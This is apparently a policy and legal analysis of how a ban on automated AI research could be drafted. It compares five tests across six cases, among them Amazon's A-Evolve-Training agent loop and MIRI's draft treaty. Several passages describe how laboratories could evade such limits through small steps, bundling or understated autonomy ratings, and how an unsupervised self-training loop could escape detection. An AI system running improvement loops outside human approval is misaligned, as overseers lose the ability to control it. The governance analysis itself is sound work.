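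Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer raised the subject. They wanted developers to report how far they had automated their research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act takes this approach. Whitesides's House office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Reporting would not stop a laboratory from making its ten changes, but outsiders would need the reports to work out the combined effect of those changes.

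The study can't show how many AI researchers oppose red lines, because the sample was not random and one researcher coded the interviews alone. The participants' arguments deserve attention whether or not they are typical.

### The case for a crude line

One participant, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule makes mistakes, but everyone can see what it requires and whether a company has followed it.

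*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that if a ban on artificial general intelligence defines the forbidden system as one that could cause human extinction, a court can't apply it until it is too late. The essay recommends that a ban name measurable precursors instead, as nuclear controls do with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Otherwise, it argues, company lawyers will look for grey areas to exploit, much as multinationals stay within tax law while achieving perhaps 80 percent of what the law was meant to prevent.

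The tax comparison is also an argument against precise lines, because tax codes are full of exact figures and companies plan around them. Amounts of plutonium are also easier to add up than research speedups. Two lots of 4 kilograms always make 8, but the combined effect of two 7 percent speedups depends on whether the time they save overlaps.

Still, a line that matches the underlying risk imperfectly can be worth keeping, just as countries set a voting age even though age is a poor measure of maturity. It matters how poor the match is and how much harm mistakes on each side would do. A limit on the share of code that AI writes misses the risk almost completely, while a limit on unauthorised changes to frontier training would track it much more closely.

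### Rules, standards and fair notice

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. Under a rule, an engineer knows exactly what she may do, but her employer also knows how close it can get to the line. A standard, such as a ban on "significantly" accelerating AI research, lets a court consider ten small changes together, but the engineer may not learn until her trial that together they broke the law.

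Treaty drafters often prefer numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which spared them from arguing over what counted as a large explosion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites this precedent for its own caps, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Research automation has no agreed unit, so anyone drafting a numerical limit on it must first choose what to count.

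The US Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that a criminal law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. This limit matters for the Sanders-Casar bill, whose penalties include long prison terms. They would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's prohibitions, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office. The word "circumvent" could cover crossing the line in small steps, but an engineer making one 7 percent change would find it hard to tell whether she was circumventing anything.

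The Constitution does not require a numerical threshold, however. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, observing that people often have to estimate a matter of degree and hope that a jury agrees. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a vague sentencing provision that made judges imagine how a crime is ordinarily committed, but it did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A ban on substantially accelerating AI research might survive on that reasoning, especially if prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew about the acceleration. A separate MIRI paper covers how the First Amendment and administrative law could also constrain model licensing and research classification.

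A sensible compromise would attach prison terms to measurable acts, such as starting an unauthorised training run, and let regulators enforce the broad standard with fines or licence suspensions. An uncertain standard is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine, because a company can challenge the fine and keep operating.

### Adding up the steps

Banking law already deals with people who split a large transaction into small ones. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must count a customer's same-day transactions together when they know about them. A separate law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still show that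 the person meant to avoid the report.

A law against splitting, like the one for bank deposits, would work badly for AI research. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of four consecutive days may have no ordinary reason to do so, and a prosecutor can point to the pattern, but a laboratory that makes ten small improvements in a year is doing normal engineering. Without evidence of intent, such as an employee's email about staying under the limit, evasion would look the same as routine work.

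Adding up the steps regardless of intent is more promising. If the law capped the total acceleration over any twelve months at 50 percent, it would stop a laboratory at its sixth change of 7 percent, because six such changes compound to just over 50 percent.

The laboratory could respond by making five changes a year. Each twelve-month total would be 40 percent, but after two years the pace would again be 1.97 times the original. A fixed starting date would close this gap, but it would bring back the problem with acceleration thresholds, which require an estimate of progress without AI. Cash totals don't have this problem, because $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday make $18,000 whatever else happened that week.

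A regulator could avoid the estimate by counting recorded events. It could set a yearly limit on changes to a frontier model's training that a laboratory adopts without anyone being able to explain them. The laboratory might respond by bundling fifty changes into one. The rule would therefore also have to count changes made by the same agents for the same purpose separately or as one project, depending on what the law needed. Tax courts do something similar when they treat a planned series of transactions as a single one, and accountants often dispute where the series begins.

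### Listing what is allowed

A safe harbour is a list of conduct that the law exempts from punishment. It could cover code completion, hyperparameter searches by a fixed program and agents that restart crashed jobs. Engineers using these tools would have fair notice that their work is legal, which a broad standard doesn't provide, and regulators could concentrate on everything else.

The protection would last only as long as the description stayed accurate. In 2021, "coding assistant" meant a program that suggested the next few lines, and by 2026 it could mean an agent that works for hours and delegates to others. A list of specific versions would be more reliable, but developers update their tools so often that the regulator's list would always be out of date. A better list would describe limits on use, such as allowing a search to change only settings a person has named in advance.

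A laboratory could also build a forbidden loop from permitted tools. One listed tool might propose experiments, another run them, and a third load the best settings into the next run. The law could withdraw protection when the tools together make and adopt changes without a human decision. That condition would bring back some uncertainty, but an engineer using one tool by itself would still know she was protected.

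Scher and colleagues propose a whitelist of approved techniques for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It is stricter than a safe harbour, under which an unlisted technique might still be legal, because it would forbid any technique that officials had not approved. Developers would have to submit their training code in advance, and officials would also approve a set of small modifications that developers could make during the run. This handles small steps well because officials would judge the set as a whole, but it would also make the approving body a bottleneck for every new idea.

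### Judging work by what it should produce

The US government tried to judge experiments on dangerous pathogens before anyone ran them. In 2014 it paused funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. A 2017 framework replaced the pause with a special review for projects expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

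Reviewers then had to decide what someone could "reasonably anticipate". In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Department of Health and Human Services had not given funding agencies a standard for interpreting the phrase. A 2024 White House policy supplied one, based on whether relevant experts would expect the outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

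Forecasting is at least as hard in AI research, where Kirgis and colleagues were surprised by how much engineering their own agents could do. Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from early results how self-improvement will proceed. If researchers found such laws, experts would have much better grounds for predicting what a project will produce.

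A test of expected results could catch a developer who splits a prohibited improvement into small steps, if officials applied it to the whole programme. Each engineer may reasonably expect a 7 percent gain, but a manager who planned ten such changes should expect a combined gain of nearly 100 percent. Companies sometimes announce such expectations. For example, Field and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the company's plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. Once a ban took effect, however, managers would have a strong reason not to write down their forecasts.

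The pathogen rules also applied mainly through research funding. Officials could ask for a description of the work before paying for it, and a scientist who misjudged the rules usually risked losing a grant rather than going to prison. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so a government would have to require licences or reports to learn about a project in advance.

### MIRI's movable boundary

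Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement restricts research, whether by people or AI systems, into better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the limits on computing, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. A division of the agreement's technical body would sort restricted research into "Controlled", which governments must monitor, and "Banned".

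Because the article covers what research produces, inspectors would not have to measure how much of the work agents did. But small steps would still be a problem, because the draft restricts training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing they require. Ten methods that each cut computing by 7 percent, none of them dramatic alone, would together cut it by just over half.

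Another version leaves much less room for small steps. *Article VIII*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, covers any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. All ten methods would count, as would much ordinary engineering, though officials could class minor methods as Controlled. The definitions in *Article II* cover data generation but exclude methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A laboratory could therefore keep improving its research agents by giving them better instructions.

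Other clauses would bar governments from breaking up clusters of chips to bring them below the monitoring threshold, or rotating small sets between sites to defeat monitoring. Article VIII would also forbid helping with banned research by funding, hosting or supervising it. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible.

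The technical body could move the boundary to cover steps that nobody foresaw. Its Research Controls division would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions as conditions changed. In an urgent case, the body's director-general could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. MIRI's *Summary* explains that either country could veto the technical body's updates, while fundamental changes to the agreement would need consensus.

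Being able to move the limit suits a field in which developers keep finding new methods. Several participants in Field and colleagues' study objected that fixed limits would soon look foolish, a problem which a movable limit avoids. The US Attorney General has a similar power to ban new drugs temporarily, because chemists kept altering banned drugs slightly to escape the list. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), noting that a defendant could still challenge the ban in court.

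Article VIII gives researchers no such way to challenge a division decision they think is mistaken. The division could turn a lawful project into a banned one, and the ban would extend to teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. It remains unresolved whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. They also cite the arms export rules that restricted private cryptography until 1996. They concede that the agreement creates some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is riskier.

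The veto restrains the technical body, but it protects governments more than researchers. It could also help a country whose laboratories benefit from small steps, since that country could block every attempt to tighten the boundary after the first thirty days. A national law could copy the movable boundary without the veto and add the protections that Article VIII lacks. Changes would apply only to future work, the regulator would publish its reasons, a court could overturn them, and researchers could get a binding answer before starting a project. Laboratories could still use each new method for some time before officials noticed it, but the regulator could restrict the tenth small step because of the nine before it, without accusing anyone of a crime for those nine.

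## How do the tests judge the same six cases?

Even a regulator that can move its boundary has to put it somewhere first. Applying all five tests to the same six cases shows what each would stop. The verdicts depend on wording, so suppose a drafter words the tests as follows:

- Human authorship: an improvement is illegal unless a person contributed significantly to conceiving it.
- Degree of autonomy: AI may not do research work at level 4 or above on Epoch AI's scale, where it completes most of a task from a high-level request.
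- Human approval: a training run may not start until someone who can explain what is new in it has approved it.
- Size of gain: AI assistance may not double the pace of AI progress.
- Gain in research ability: a developer may not produce a model much better at AI research than its current best.

Five of the six cases are familiar. A researcher lists nine combinations of settings and a program tries them all. Anthropic trains a model on another model's judgments of harm, as in Constitutional AI. AlphaEvolve writes the tiling rule that speeds up a kernel in Gemini's training. An engineer works out a new learning-rate schedule and has a coding agent add it to the training code. In the hypothetical case, each model trains its successor in a loop with no human decisions. The sixth is a real experiment that comes closer to that loop than the others.

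### A-Evolve-Training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's open Nemotron family. The goal came from a public contest in which entrants start from the same model and try to raise its score on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must work out a hidden rule and apply it.

People chose the base model and built a workspace with the data pipeline, training code and evaluation code, which agents could copy but not overwrite. People also wrote a "constitution" of standing rules that the agents could not edit. One rule made the contest's public leaderboard the authority on whether a change had worked.

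The system then ran four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. In each round, eight agents copied the workspace. One reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, and each of the others tried changing a different part of the method, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule. They edited the code, launched the training runs, repaired failures and reported the results. Another agent combined the reports and looked up the leaderboard scores. A supervising agent then rewrote the search policy, which set the working recipe and listed the directions to pursue or abandon in the next round.

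The original workspace scored 0.80, and the four rounds reached 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, so the system closed six-sevenths of the gap between its starting point and that entry. On 1 June 2026 it ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries.

Shi and colleagues are more interested in what happened after the third round. The agents had raised the score on their internal test to 0.93, largely by training the model on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score had barely moved. The supervising agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and told the others to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But the supervising agent was applying a rule that people had already written into the constitution, which was to trust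 the leaderboard and watch the gap between the two scores.

The result comes from a single campaign on one model and one contest, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They call the leaderboard score "held-out", but the agents used it to choose between changes. By the standard in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a fair final test needs tasks that played no part in such choices. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that programs have refined their own performance through feedback for decades, and that it is much harder to get AI to do the research that leads to a more powerful successor.

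### The verdicts

| Case | Human authorship | Degree of autonomy | Human approval | Size of gain | Gain in research ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter sweep | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Post-training on AI feedback | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
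| Engineer directing a coding agent | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted |
| A-Evolve-Training | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Loop with no human decisions | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Unclear | Unclear |

The sweep is the only case on which all five tests agree, and they all permit it. The researcher thought of every combination before the program tried it, and she can explain all nine. The autonomy test permits the sweep only because a fixed search program does not count as AI. A law would have to state this exclusion, since the program does the whole search unattended.

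The feedback run's level depends on whether grading answers is a research task in its own right. If it is, that task would be at level 5, because the model did nearly all of the grading for harm. If grading is only one part of designing and running the training, the level is low, because people did most of the work. The other tests permit the run because people devised the method and can explain it, and because the run made the model less harmful rather than better at research. The research-ability test might prohibit using the same method to train a model on judgments of its research code.

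The authorship and approval tests disagree about AlphaEvolve's kernel because the system wrote the new rule but people chose to use it. The authorship test prohibits the result because Novikov and colleagues supplied the problem, a starting program and a request for a shorter running time, but not the invention. The approval test permits it because the rule changes only how the calculation is divided, so it cannot produce wrong answers, and people can be confident of that without knowing why the rule is fast. The gain is also tiny compared with the threshold. Google would need about 220 separate savings of 1 percent in one year to reach the extra ninefold gain that doubles the pace in Anthropic's illustration.

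The engineer conceived the schedule and directed the agent closely, so her work passes the authorship and autonomy tests. The approval test depends on whether she, or whoever approves the training run, understood the agent's code. The size-of-gain test depends on whether officials judge her project alone or together with everything her colleagues did with agents that year. Her schedule alone will not double the pace of progress, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace suggests that many such projects combined might.

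In A-Evolve-Training, nobody conceived the winning recipe, directed the agents or approved the runs they launched, so the three tests of human involvement prohibit it. The developer could argue that people approved the whole campaign at the start, but those people could not have explained recipes that did not yet exist. The other two tests permit it because it produced a small model that scored slightly below the best human entry.

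The tests split the same way on the hypothetical loop, but those based on results cannot classify it in advance. If each successor is only slightly better than the last, and research gets harder faster than the successors improve, the loop never doubles the pace of progress. It would therefore stay legal under those tests, and nobody would be supervising it if it began to work well.

### Did A-Evolve-Training become a better researcher?

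The research-ability test permits A-Evolve-Training as long as officials test the model. The improved Nemotron model did none of the research, and no winning recipe replaced the original workspace. *MetaRSI / RSI2* counts a system in its census of self-improvement only if the modified system becomes the basis for the next round, which this model never did.

However, the search policy did carry over from round to round, so the research process might have improved even though the model played no part in it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a "swap test" to check for such improvement. Researchers apply an earlier and a later version of the improvement process to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results. The paper examined 26 studies that claimed a better improvement process, and only 4 had made this comparison.

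A-Evolve-Training came close to a swap test, since every round began with the same workspace and eight agents, and later rounds scored higher. But each policy contained the working recipe from earlier rounds, so the later agents may have done better because they started with better answers, without being any better at finding new ones. Shi and colleagues could check by removing the accumulated recipe from the first and last policies and giving them to agents working on an unfamiliar model. If the last policy still led to better results, officials who tested the whole research system might reach a different verdict from those who tested only the model.

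### Autonomy together with size of gain

To say which verdicts are wrong, we first need a view of the right ones. A ban should permit the sweep, the feedback run, the engineer's work and AlphaEvolve's kernel, because they all leave people in control and speed up research only a little. It should prohibit the loop with no human decisions. A-Evolve-Training is arguable. There was little reason to stop it as Amazon ran it, on a small model and a set of puzzles, but the same campaign on a developer's best model would remove people from much of frontier post-training.

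On that view, the autonomy test wrongly stops both the kernel and A-Evolve-Training. Raising its threshold to level 5 would allow the kernel, but a laboratory could then run almost the whole loop at level 4 with a nominal supervisor.

If the law instead prohibited AI-led work only when AI had also doubled the pace of progress, the kernel and A-Evolve-Training would become legal. The feedback run would be legal whatever level officials assigned to the grading. The engineer would no longer have to worry about her colleagues' output, because the agent does not lead her work.

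The drawback is that the loop with no human decisions is also legal until the pace has doubled. The autonomy test alone would have prohibited it from the first day. A drafter could count expected doublings, as Anthropic does, but the company running the loop could dispute the forecast.

Another problem arises if officials measure the gain across a whole laboratory. If Anthropic's pace had crossed the threshold in August 2026, the 26 percent of its AI research and development that Claude led would have become illegal at once, including any kernel tuning that saved 1 percent. AlphaEvolve's rule would be legal one year and illegal the next because of what other teams had done. Prohibiting work that fails either test would not help, because the autonomy test would again rule out the kernel work and A-Evolve-Training.

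### Autonomy together with approval

Now suppose the law lets AI lead research, but requires someone who can explain the resulting changes to approve them before they enter a training run. Work that AI does not lead needs no special approval. The kernel is legal because people tested the rule and decided to use it. The feedback run is legal at either level because its designers can explain the method. The loop with no human decisions is illegal from the start, and officials can tell without measuring its progress.

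An engineer who directs an agent closely and then accepts its code without reading it would break the approval rule on its own but not the combined rule. However, the approval rule on its own would cover every change an agent writes, and reviewers could not read them all. The combined rule would also give a laboratory a reason to rate its projects at level 3 when they belonged at level 4.

A-Evolve-Training remains illegal. An exemption for small models would correct that verdict, but it would not cover the system's later uses. Shi and colleagues report that they have also used it to post-train Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. They had no human entries to compare these with, so they claim only that the loop runs at that size. A threshold would also have to count the computing power that went into the base model, as the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill does, because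 post-training uses so little that the agents' own runs might never reach a limit.

Each combination gets five of the six cases right. Until the pace has doubled, autonomy with size of gain fails to stop the loop that runs with no human decisions. Autonomy with approval wrongly stops A-Evolve-Training. The second mistake is less serious because it blocks experiments on small models, while the first leaves legal the system that a ban most needs to cover. The research-ability test on its own may also fail to stop the loop.

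None of the six cases is a whole laboratory, though. Under autonomy with approval, a company could still legally double its pace if its staff understood and approved changes quickly enough. A drafter who wanted to prevent that could use the combined rule to judge individual projects and apply the size-of-gain test to the whole company, with a regulator ordering a slowdown.
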